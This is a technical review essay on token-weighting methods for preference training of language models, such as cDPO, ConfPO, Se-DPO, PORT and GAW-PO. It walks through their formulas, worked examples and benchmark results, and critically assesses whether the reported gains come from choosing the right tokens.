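A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so a token's importance can be partly tested. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang et al., 2024) examined 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to school problems from GSM8K and half to harder problems from the MATH dataset. After each token, the researchers had the model finish the solution 64 times and counted the correct answers. The paper calls a token critical if no completion from that point is correct and fewer than 5 per cent are correct from any later point.

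Of the 200 solutions, 199 contained a critical token. In one, it was "owed", which made the calculation go wrong where "paid" would have worked. Banning the critical token and letting the model choose another produced the right answer in about 30 per cent of single attempts. The critical token differed from the one human annotators had marked as the error in 65 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 per cent of the MATH ones, where the critical token usually came first.

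This test is too expensive for a training set, because it needs about 580,000 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH one. For training, Lin and colleagues use a contrast between two models, one fine-tuned on correct solutions and the other on incorrect ones. Their method, cDPO, calculates a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t=\frac{1}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^2}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

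where $Z_t$ makes the scores of all candidate tokens add up to 1. Tokens in the rejected solution get a weight of $1-s_t$, and tokens in the chosen one keep a weight of 1. Suppose the only candidates are "paid", with probabilities of 0.7 under $\pi^+$ and 0.3 under $\pi^-$, and "owed", with the reverse. Then "owed" gets a weight of 0.93 in a rejected solution, while "paid" would get 0.07.

If both models give a token a probability near 1, its weight is close to zero, which protects routine correct steps. But the score depends on the token's probability as well as on the contrast between the models. If both models give ten wordings equal probability, each wording has a score of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, even though none is an error.

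Across three models, cDPO averaged 77.2 per cent on GSM8K and 33.4 per cent on MATH500, a test set from MATH. The better of two DPO runs averaged 71.3 and 30.5, and RPO, which adds a term that directly rewards the chosen response, averaged 75.4 and 32.3. The chosen solutions became more likely during training with cDPO and less likely with DPO.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of tokens. Because the weights are below 1, Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO, which also doubled the updates to the chosen solutions, whose weights hadn't shrunk. Comparing cDPO with a run that reduces all rejected weights equally, at the same learning rate, would show how much the contrast adds.

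### A separate β for each token

*TGDPO* takes token rewards from a finished DPO model and uses them to adjust β for each token. With $\hat r_t$ for β times that model's log-ratio, the coefficients are

$$\beta(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\ \text{ in the chosen response},\qquad \beta(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\ \text{ in the rejected response}$$

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. Tokens that the earlier model favoured get larger updates in the chosen response and smaller ones in the rejected response.

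In four settings with Llama and Gemma models, TGDPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than DPO's, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 2.2 to 4.3 points higher. On MT-Bench, TGDPO did worse than DPO in one setting, with a win rate of 45.0 per cent against 46.3. When the researchers kept training Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 43.9 per cent, while DPO's was 30.7, about the same as before training.

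The best result used α = 0.5 and token rewards with a β of 0.01. With these values, the formula as written turns a log-ratio of 2 into a weight of 1.01. Unless the implementation rescales the token rewards, the weights are almost equal, so the gains probably have another cause.

The quality of the token rewards also made little difference. When the rewards came from a weaker DPO model, with a win rate of 34.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 41.7, TGDPO's win rate fell only from 43.9 to 42.8 per cent. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but the result would be the same if the exact rewards hardly mattered.

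### The problem of circularity

Most of these second models were trained on the same whole-response labels as the final model, and their own training gave every token equal weight. If equal weights make important tokens hard to find, it isn't obvious why a model trained that way should be able to identify them.

| Method | Models compared | Source of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, prompts | one model under opposite instructions | the model's existing knowledge |
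| TIS-DPO, fine-tuning | imitators of chosen and rejected responses | preference labels |
| TIS-DPO, DPO | DPO models with normal and swapped labels | preference labels |
| SePO | DPO model and its starting point | preference labels |
| cDPO | imitators of correct and incorrect solutions | final answers |
| TGDPO | DPO model and its reference | preference labels |

SePO and TGDPO both rely on the result from Rafailov and colleagues that DPO implicitly learns token rewards. But that result applies to an ideal model, and many assignments of token rewards fit the same labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the scores depends on the data.

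A single label can't show which word made an answer unsafe, but a model trained on thousands of labeled pairs can learn that "unethical" appears mostly in chosen responses and detailed instructions for fraud mostly in rejected ones. The second round of training can then apply this knowledge to each pair. This second round adds no new information, but it may use the existing labels more efficiently.

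The same process can reinforce mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that their weights increased with token position in long responses, both chosen and rejected, and they attribute this bias to the DPO-trained contrasting models. Multiplying the weights by 0.995 for each further token raised the share of safe responses from 96.7 to 97.9 per cent. They could correct this bias because it was visible in a plot of the average weights, but an error about content would be harder to notice.

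To test the effect of wrong labels, they swapped 20 per cent of them. The share of safe responses fell by 9.2 points under DPO but only 3.5 under the DPO-based version of TIS-DPO. This is encouraging, although they don't specify whether the contrasting models also trained on the swapped labels. If those models trained on the correct labels, the weights would have carried information that DPO didn't have.

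They also asked GPT-4 to pick out the words that made a response harmless. On average, these words ranked at the 88th percentile of TIS-DPO's weights with the DPO-based contrast, the 78th with fine-tuning and the 69th with prompts. This is fairly good evidence that the weights track words related to safety, but the result may not carry over to subjects where the important words are less conspicuous. Gu and colleagues found that SePO did worse on factual questions than DPO with equal weights.

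A stronger second model could supply information that the labels lack. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) selects tokens by comparing a reference model with the model being trained, and keeps the top 40 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had a win rate of 13.4 per cent with ordinary DPO, 14.5 per cent with token selection using a reference model of the same size, and 22.5 per cent using one with 10 billion parameters. But a baseline that transferred the larger model's preferences without selecting tokens reached 20.3 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from access to a better model.

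### The added cost

TIS-DPO with trained contrasting models takes about three times as much computation as DPO, because it trains two extra models of the same size. When Liu and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs to match this, its share of safe responses rose from 74.4 to 79.8 per cent. This was still far below TIS-DPO's 96.7 per cent, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gap. Creating the contrast with prompts instead avoids the additional training, but both prompted versions of the model still have to process every response.

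SePO reduces the compute needed by using a small oracle that can score data for several larger models. In the experiments, the oracle and the trained model always shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizers differed, the oracle's scores would have to be mapped onto the trained model's tokens. Discarding 70 per cent of the tokens saves less than 70 per cent of the training compute, because the model must still process the discarded tokens as context for the rest.

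For cDPO, Lin and colleagues estimate that the contrast takes 0.002 per cent as much computation as testing every token by repeated continuation. The estimate counts a pass over a whole solution the same as the generation of a single token, so it overstates the saving, though the saving would still be very large. It also leaves out the 64 solutions per question that they generated to train the two models. TGDPO needs a complete DPO run before its own training can start, which is a small burden only for developers who already have a DPO model.

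## How are weights read from the model being trained?

Using a second model to weight tokens takes extra computation, and if that model learned from the same labels, it can reproduce their errors. Several methods instead take the weights from the model being trained or from the frozen copy used as its reference. Possible signals include a token's probability, gradients, attention and the log-ratio itself. None of these directly measures what readers prefer, so each method depends on an assumption about what makes a token important.

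### Training on improbable tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, start from the idea in psycholinguistics that an unexpected word carries more information than a predictable one. If a tokenizer splits the number 22 into two tokens, the first 2 may be hard to predict and the second easy. ConfPO keeps only the tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their response. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the tokens it keeps, the margin is

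$$m_{\text{ConfPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|S_w|}\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})-\frac{\beta}{|S_l|}\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})-\gamma$$

This is SimPO's margin restricted to the selected tokens. If a response has five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.4, the average is 0.69. The second and fifth tokens are below it, so they get a weight of 1/2 each and the others get zero. The selection needs no extra computation because training already produces these probabilities.

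The share of tokens that qualify also changes as the model learns, rising from about 40 per cent at the start to 45 per cent for Mistral-7B and 49 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A chosen token tends to stop qualifying once training has raised its probability above the average, whereas a rejected token still qualifies as training lowers its probability.

Yoon and colleagues found that improbable tokens have larger gradients. This is expected, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. In a more informative experiment, they ran SimPO on all tokens, on only those with above-average probability, and on only those with below-average probability. All three versions learned to rank the training pairs, but training on only the above-average tokens left AlpacaEval 2 scores unchanged or lowered them, while training on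 only the below-average tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

The main comparison uses two base models with some fine-tuning and two finished chat models. The table shows win rates (%), which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.1 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
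| Mistral-7B, chat | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 25.4 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 43.8 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

ConfPO beat SimPO every time, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard deviation of the raw win rate is about 1.6. For the Llama base model, the raw win rate rose much more, from 25.7 to 32.7 per cent, but ConfPO's answers were also 52 per cent longer than SimPO's. On Arena-Hard, ConfPO's win rates range from 16.9 to 32.8, but the appendix gives the same confidence interval, 15.1 to 18.0, for all four models, so at least three of the intervals must be wrong.

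Selecting the same share of tokens at random lowered the length-controlled win rate to 23.3 per cent for the Mistral base model and 24.0 per cent for the Llama base model, both below SimPO on all tokens. So it matters which tokens ConfPO keeps. But random selection drops many tokens with large gradients, while ConfPO mostly drops tokens that barely affect the update. The control therefore shows that improbable tokens are more useful for training than random ones, but not that they are the tokens readers care about.

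When applied to DPO's loss instead of SimPO's, the same selection raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1 to 23.3 per cent for Mistral and from 25.4 to 29.4 per cent for Llama. These gains are larger, but this version sums the selected log-ratios without dividing by their number, so its total weight is less than half of DPO's, which has much the same effect as a smaller β.

Yoon and colleagues also claim that ConfPO reduces over-optimisation. As preference training moves a model away from its reference, its performance tends to rise, peak and then fall, because the model starts to exploit flaws in the reward. Yoon and colleagues trained the two base models with many settings and plotted performance against the KL divergence from the starting point. ConfPO's curve lay above SimPO's for both models, so it performed better at the same divergence. They suggest that less of ConfPO's divergence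 comes from irrelevant tokens. That is plausible, but they show only the total divergence, not how it was distributed across tokens.

### Gradients and attention

A token can also count as important because it influences something else the model computes. TI-DPO, which Yang and colleagues combined with a curve that favours the middle of a response, measures this influence with gradients. The model reads the response up to its last position, and $z_{\max}$ is the highest raw score it gives to any candidate for the next token. With $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents it in the model's input, and $P$ for the position curve, the weights are

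$$I_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial z_{\max}}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_1,\qquad w_i=\lambda\,\frac{I_i}{\sum_j I_j}+(1-\lambda)\,P(i)$$

The norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gradient and the curve each contribute to a token's weight. Suppose a token in the middle of a 300-token response has 2 per cent of the total gradient. The curve, scaled to add up to 1, gives it 0.56 per cent. With λ = 0.5, its share is 1.28 per cent, nearly four times what equal weights would give it. Yang and colleagues add the curve partly because gradients are noisy.

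They describe a critical token as one that strongly affects the reward, but the gradient they compute shows which tokens affect the model's prediction of how the response ends, not which affect a reward. That may be a sensible target if the response ends with the answer to a maths problem, but if it ends with a polite offer of further help, the tokens with the largest weights may be the ones that make such an offer likely. The calculation also ignores the preference label and the other response.

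TI-DPO's second part is a triplet loss, a technique for teaching a model which of two examples a third one should resemble. During training, the model generates a new response $y$, with the chosen response as its starting context. The loss then compares the log-ratios of the new response with those of the chosen and the rejected one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ d(y,y_w)-d(y,y_l)+\alpha\big)$$

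If the new response is at a distance $d$ of 0.4 from the chosen response and 0.7 from the rejected one, and the required gap α is 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the new response is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one by at least 0.5. This training signal is unrelated to token weights, so comparing DPO with the full method can't isolate the effect of the weights.

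Yang and colleagues report that TI-DPO averaged 62.3 over their benchmarks, the highest of the methods they compared. It scored 67.0 on HumanEval, a coding test, 62.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 75.7 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. They also prove that TI-DPO has a tighter bound on its loss than DPO. The tighter bound is weak evidence of a better model, since unequal weights can lower the loss without changing any token probabilities.

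Huang and colleagues use attention instead, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to its next computation. Their method, AttentionPO, shows the reference model the prompt and both responses, without the label, and asks which response is better. The model must reply with a single token, A or B. AttentionPO takes the last layer's attention from that verdict to each response token and averages it over the layer's attention heads. It then swaps the order of the responses, repeats the process and averages the two results. After rescaling, the shares $a_t$ in each response add up to 1, and the weight is

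$$w_t=|y|\,a_t$$

In a 269-token response, a token with 2 per cent of the attention gets a weight of 5.4. AttentionPO computes the weights once, before training, using two extra passes through the reference model for each pair.

The main reported gains are over the model's starting point, so they combine the benefit of the weights with the benefit of preference training in general. The lead over SimPO is much smaller.

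| Comparison | AlpacaEval (win rate, points) | MT-Bench (score) | Arena-Hard (win rate, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the starting model, Llama-3-8B base | +12 | +1.05 | +40 |
| Over the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +27 | +1.41 | +14 |
| Over SimPO, at most | +4 | +0.20 | – |

### "True", "Yes" and "No"

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average share of attention among those that occur at least 100 times. For chosen responses, the base model's top ten include "True", "Neutral", "False", "No", "Negative", "Positive" and "Yes". The Instruct model's list also has negations such as "doesn" and "wouldn" (the tokenizer splits off the rest), along with "(Note" and "Explanation".

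Some of these words could easily determine which response is better. If the task is to say whether a review is positive, the word "Negative" is the whole answer. A negation such as "doesn't" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Another possible explanation is the judging prompt. When the model is about to output its verdict, it may attend to words that resemble labels, whether or not they are correct. "Yes" and "No" may stand out because the model is choosing between two options. AttentionPO also doesn't check whether the verdict agrees with the preference label, so attention from a wrong verdict counts as much as attention from a correct one.

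Huang and colleagues' ranking of tokens also favours tokens from short responses. They average each token's share of its response, and a token's share averages 50 per cent in a two-token response but 0.4 per cent in a response of 269 tokens. Words like "True" and "Neutral" are typical of one-word answers to classification questions. In a two-token answer, a share of 50 per cent corresponds to a weight of 1, the same as in DPO. Ranking by $w_t$ would remove this effect.

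The list therefore can't show whether the attention reflects quality. One test would be to change the prompt, for example by asking for a grade from 1 to 10, and see whether the same tokens still rank highest. A stronger test would be to compare the weights with independent labels, such as the sentence labels that Gu and colleagues used for factual errors.

### Reward size and noise

Zhao and colleagues' Se-DPO bases its token weights on the log-ratios that DPO already computes. A log-ratio far from zero means that training has changed the token's probability a lot. That change may reflect a real preference or just noise, so the weight should account for both possibilities.

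The rule that the best weight is proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$, the size of a token's true reward divided by the variance of the noise, follows from a short calculation. If the noise is independent across tokens, the weighted sum has a noise variance of $\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2$. Zhao and colleagues minimise this while holding the signal $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ at a constant $C$. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for this constraint, the derivative with respect to each weight must be zero at the minimum:

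$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_t}\left[\sum_s c_s^2\sigma_s^2-\mu\Big(\sum_s c_s|r_s^*|-C\Big)\right]=2c_t\sigma_t^2-\mu|r_t^*|=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c_t=\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here is the rule for three tokens, with the weights scaled to average 1:

| Token | Size of reward | Noise variance | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
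| C | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Token B has as large a reward as token A but four times the noise variance, so it gets a quarter of A's weight. If all three rewards favour the correct ranking, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1.84 with equal weights to 2.29 with these weights.

Neither the true reward nor the noise is known during training, so Se-DPO uses the current implicit reward in place of the true reward and the reference model's entropy in place of the noise. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. In a test run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of each token's implicit reward over the second half of training. But that variance measures how much the reward moved from checkpoint to checkpoint, and some of the movement may have been learning rather than noise.

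Se-DPO feeds both signals into a very small neural network, which learns the token weights along with the language model, instead of dividing one signal by the other. Zhao and colleagues also tried the plain ratio, but it was not consistently better than either signal alone. The derivation is therefore a reason to consider these two signals but doesn't explain the method's results.

### Weights that change during training

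Zhao and colleagues argue that weights fixed in advance become outdated as the model trains. In a separate run, they found that the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest weights early in training overlapped by only 33.6 per cent with the top 20 per cent at the end. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20 per cent. According to the paper's conclusion, the overlap was 56 per cent when tokens were ranked by the size of the implicit reward instead.

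The weights change during training, but this doesn't show that later weights are better or that a model needs the early ones at all. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a version that computes the weights once and freezes them. It gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, far less than Se-DPO. However, they froze the weights at the end of an initial equal-weight phase, about 4 per cent into training. Log-ratios are still close to zero then, so this is about the worst time to freeze the weights. Freezing the weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer test.

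The main experiments used preference pairs ranked by a reward model, either ArmoRM or PairRM. The table gives the change from DPO to Se-DPO, with raw win rates for the first two benchmarks.

| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
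| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large for a token-weighting method, and longer answers explain only a little of them. With Llama-3-8B and ArmoRM, Se-DPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 were 21 per cent longer than DPO's, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 38.2 to 47.4 per cent. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took about 7 per cent longer with Se-DPO than with DPO.

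The MT-Bench result for the same Llama model is worrying, because 6.9 is a full point below the score before preference training. Its win rate on MT-Bench also fell, from 46.3 to 40.0 per cent. For the PairRM version, Zhao and colleagues report scores of at least 9.4 out of 10 in writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. They don't break down the DPO score by category, but the first four scores are so close to the maximum that most of the drop from 8.0 to 7.4 must come from reasoning, coding, mathematics or the extraction of information. SePO, which drops tokens altogether, also did less well in mathematics and coding.

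The results also depend heavily on when the weights switch on. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1 per cent when the weights were on from the start, 28.8 when training used equal weights for the first 4 per cent, 22.8 for the first 20 per cent and 25.2 for the first 50 per cent. Two of these four are below DPO's 23.2. There is no obvious reason for the win rate to rise and fall like this, so some of the lead at the default setting may be luck.

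### Resisting wrong labels

If someone labels a pair the wrong way round, DPO pushes every token in the wrong direction. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights to limit the damage. They compare the gradient from noisy labels with the gradient from correct ones and look for weights that keep the difference small without straying far from equality. Minimising an upper bound on the difference gives

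$$w_t\propto e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert}$$

where η is the probability that the label is wrong and $\delta_t$ is the chosen token's log-ratio at position $t$ minus the rejected token's. Tokens with large gradients in doubtful pairs should count least.

Since η is unknown and token gradients are expensive, PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the token probabilities in a training batch and gives each token its percentile, $F$, between 0 and 1. The two tokens at position $t$ then share the weight

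$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F^{\,l}_t-F^{\,w}_t)},\qquad \gamma=1.5,\quad \rho=0.3$$

If the chosen token is at the 80th percentile and the rejected one at the 30th, the weight is 1.74; if the percentiles are swapped, it is 1.29. PORT thus treats a label as doubtful where the model gives the rejected token the higher probability. This is sensible if the model is usually right, but the model may have a lot to learn from such a pair. Also, once the two responses diverge, tokens at the same position may be unrelated.

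Over 8,752 tokens, the correlation between the substitute and the theoretical quantity was only 0.45, so the substitute accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on AlpacaFarm after reversing 30 per cent of the labels. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, and the table shows the average win rates (%) over three runs. SamS, the strongest baseline, chooses which pairs to train on.

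| Model | DPO | SamS | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 56.8 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 53.8 | 53.6 |

They also trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data and used a classifier to judge the answers to 100 risky prompts. As the share of reversed labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the share of safe answers fell from 45 to 38 per cent under DPO but only from 56 to 53 per cent under PORT. PORT's lead over DPO is large enough to take seriously, but its lead over the best competing method is only 2 to 5 answers out of 100, which could be chance. An answer can also count as safe without being good. When asked about taking a sister for a walk and pushing her into a river, the PORT model rambled about Mother's Day, and the answer was classed as harmless.

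Treating tokens differently may not explain much of the gain. The largest possible gap between percentiles is 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. Even the lowest-weighted token counts for more than it does under DPO, and the typical weight is about 1.5, which is similar to raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.15. In a search over settings, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the average margin on held-out pairs. Changing ρ, which controls the differences between tokens, changed the margin by at most 17 per cent for a given γ. The search didn't include ρ = 0, which would have given all tokens the same weight, and the baselines include no other token-weighting method.

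### Where the signals disagree

Suppose the chosen response begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and both continue for a few sentences. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.1. The average token probability in the rejected response is 0.7.

| Method | What makes a token important | Likely weight of "Sydney" |
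|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | a low probability | zero, because 0.8 is above the average |
| TI-DPO | influence on the end of the response, and a middle position | fairly low, unless the ending depends on the city |
| AttentionPO | attention from the verdict | high, if the judge compares the cities |
| Se-DPO | a large log-ratio where the reference model is certain | low at first, higher if training moves its probability |
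| PORT | a chosen token that outranks the rejected one | lower than for most tokens |

The person who labelled the pair would probably identify "Sydney" as the error. ConfPO ignores that token because the model is confident in it, while PORT treats the same confidence as a hint that the label is wrong. ConfPO can still correct the error in this pair because it selects "Canberra" in the chosen response. Raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers that of "Sydney", since the two tokens compete for the same position. They would not compete directly if the chosen response had stated the fact in a different sentence.

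ConfPO and the rule behind Se-DPO disagree in the opposite way at uncertain positions. When many words could come next, as at the start of a story, whichever word the response uses has a low probability. ConfPO therefore selects that word, while the rule behind Se-DPO would discount it because high entropy makes the log-ratio unreliable.

Methods that compare the two responses can weight the same tokens in opposite ways, even when they measure the same thing. OTPO gives more weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response, on the grounds that shared content is more likely to be relevant. AAO, a method from 2025, gives such tokens less weight. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar hidden vectors because both are Australian cities, OTPO would give the error more weight and AAO would give it less. AAO's weighting would be better for a stock phrase that appears in both responses.

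## Do the gains come from choosing the right tokens?

OTPO and AAO rest on nearly opposite assumptions about which tokens matter, yet both reportedly beat DPO. If both results hold, choosing the right tokens can't be the whole explanation. Token weights also change how much each response counts in total, how strongly the loss penalises the rejected response, and how quickly the margin grows. Any of these changes could improve a model even if the tokens were weighted arbitrarily.

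### What a control has to hold fixed

Multiplying every weight by the same number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. Lowering only the rejected weights is less simple. If every chosen token keeps a weight of 1 and every rejected token gets a constant weight $c$, the margin splits into two parts:

$$\beta\Big(\sum_t\ell^{\,w}_t-c\sum_t\ell^{\,l}_t\Big)=c\,\beta\Big(\sum_t\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_t\ell^{\,l}_t\Big)+(1-c)\,\beta\sum_t\ell^{\,w}_t$$

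The first part is DPO's margin with a smaller β. The second rewards the chosen response for becoming more likely, regardless of what happens to the rejected one. In the first worked example, the log-ratios added up to 0.3 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one, and β was 0.1. Setting $c$ to 0.5 gives a margin of 0.055, with 0.04 from the first part and 0.015 from the second. An extra reward for the chosen response is a known remedy for likelihood displacement, so a lighter penalty on rejected tokens may help even if it is the same for all of them.

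Different controls remove different explanations.

| Comparison run | Same total weight? | Same spread of weights? | What the remaining gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 1 | not usually | no | every effect at once |
| One constant per response, equal to its average weight | yes | no | spread and choice of tokens |
| Random weights with the same average | roughly | not usually | choice of tokens, plus any difference in spread |
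| The method's own weights, shuffled within each response | yes | yes | choice of tokens |

The spread of the weights matters because uneven weights can produce larger updates than equal ones with the same total. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that Se-DPO improves on DPO even when its only signal is the size of the log-ratio. Se-DPO keeps the average weight at 1, so a change in total weight can't explain the improvement, but the spread could.

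### How GAW-PO weights rejected tokens

Dutulescu and colleagues proposed GAW-PO, which estimates, for each rejected token, whether penalising it would also make the chosen response less likely. The method does not change the weights of the chosen tokens. They ran both a constant-weight and a random-weight control.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g_{\text{pair}}$ the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair. If their inner product is positive, a small step that makes the token less likely makes the chosen response less likely too. GAW-PO also compares $g_t$ with $g_{\text{global}}$, the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset, and uses the larger of the two inner products:

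$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g_{\text{global}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u|s_u|}\right)$$

Suppose a rejected response has four tokens with scores of 10, 1, 0 and −5. Dividing by 10 gives 1, 0.1, 0 and −0.5, and the weights are 0.27, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62. The first token gets the lightest penalty because suppressing it would harm the chosen response the most.

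GAW-PO thus gives the least weight to the rejected tokens that contribute most to the inner product behind likelihood displacement. It differs from the analysis by Yuan and colleagues in scaling up the gradients of chosen tokens that the model already predicts confidently, because otherwise a few surprising tokens would determine the direction of $g_{\text{pair}}$.

Computing a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would take far too much compute, so GAW-PO attaches a small adapter with about 160 million parameters to the frozen model and computes the gradients there. The adapter is never trained, and the preference training that follows updates the full model. Computing the token weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

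In one published example, the prompt asks for a JSON array and no other text. The rejected response begins with a code fence, the mark that opens or closes a block of code. This opening fence gets a high weight and the closing one a lower weight. In another example, the prompt has no such instruction, and the opening fence also gets a low weight. These weights look sensible, but three hand-picked examples can't show how often the weights are sensible.

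GAW-PO gives a weight of at most 0.73 to the token that conflicts most with the chosen response, and 0.5 to an unrelated token. The average weight across the dataset is 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it among their tokens.

### The re-run of earlier methods

Dutulescu and colleagues started every method from the same version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model already fine-tuned on example answers. They trained each model for one epoch on about 209,000 English preference pairs, then tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, none of which uses a model as a judge. The table gives average scores over three runs with different random seeds.

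| Method | Learning rate | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 39.86 |
| DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.34 |
| TI-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.91 |
| AAO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.52 |
| GAW-PO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.99 |

Two of the three earlier token-weighting methods did slightly worse than DPO. The third, TIS-DPO, did better by 0.32 points, which is about one and a half standard errors if errors on the different benchmarks are independent. The re-run also changes some details of the original methods. It leaves out TI-DPO's triplet loss, uses fixed values for two thresholds that AAO learns, and normalises TIS-DPO's weights within each response.

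GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points over DPO is too large to be sampling noise, but nearly three quarters of it comes from two benchmarks. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, but trailed it by 3.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

A bigger problem is that GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both methods at GAW-PO's learning rate and varied β from 0.2 to 0.002. The two performed similarly at the larger values of β, and DPO did best around 0.02. The higher learning rate may explain much of GAW-PO's lead in the main comparison, where β was 0.1.

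At least some of the reported spread across the three seeds comes from generating the test answers. The starting model's GPQA score has a standard deviation of 1.74 points across the runs, although nobody retrained it. The spread therefore doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

### Constant and random weights at a very small β

The stronger evidence for GAW-PO comes from β = 0.002. DPO lost almost all of its performance at that setting, while GAW-PO had its best average, which was higher than DPO's best at any β tested.

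With a very small β, training can keep pushing rejected responses down for much longer. The factor σ(−m) slows learning on a pair once its margin m is large, but at β = 0.002 the sums of log-ratios must differ by 1,100 to reach a margin of 2.2. The smaller β also doesn't make the steps much smaller, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size.

For the first control, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average under GAW-PO. For the second, they drew each rejected token's weight at random between 0 and 1. Averaging their benchmark scores by subject gives:

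| Subject | Starting model | GAW-PO | Constant weight | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 benchmarks) | 23.0 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning (2) | 51.5 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Code (3) | 48.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Question answering (2) | 49.1 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| All 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

The constant weight prevented the collapse and achieved about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model, so most of the gain doesn't depend on which tokens the method protects. Choosing between tokens added the remaining 2.1 points, nearly four fifths of which came from code.

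In mathematics, selecting tokens gave no advantage. All three versions improved on the starting model by about 8 points, and GAW-PO was marginally the worst. GAW-PO is meant to protect correct steps in rejected solutions, but on these benchmarks a uniformly lighter penalty worked just as well.

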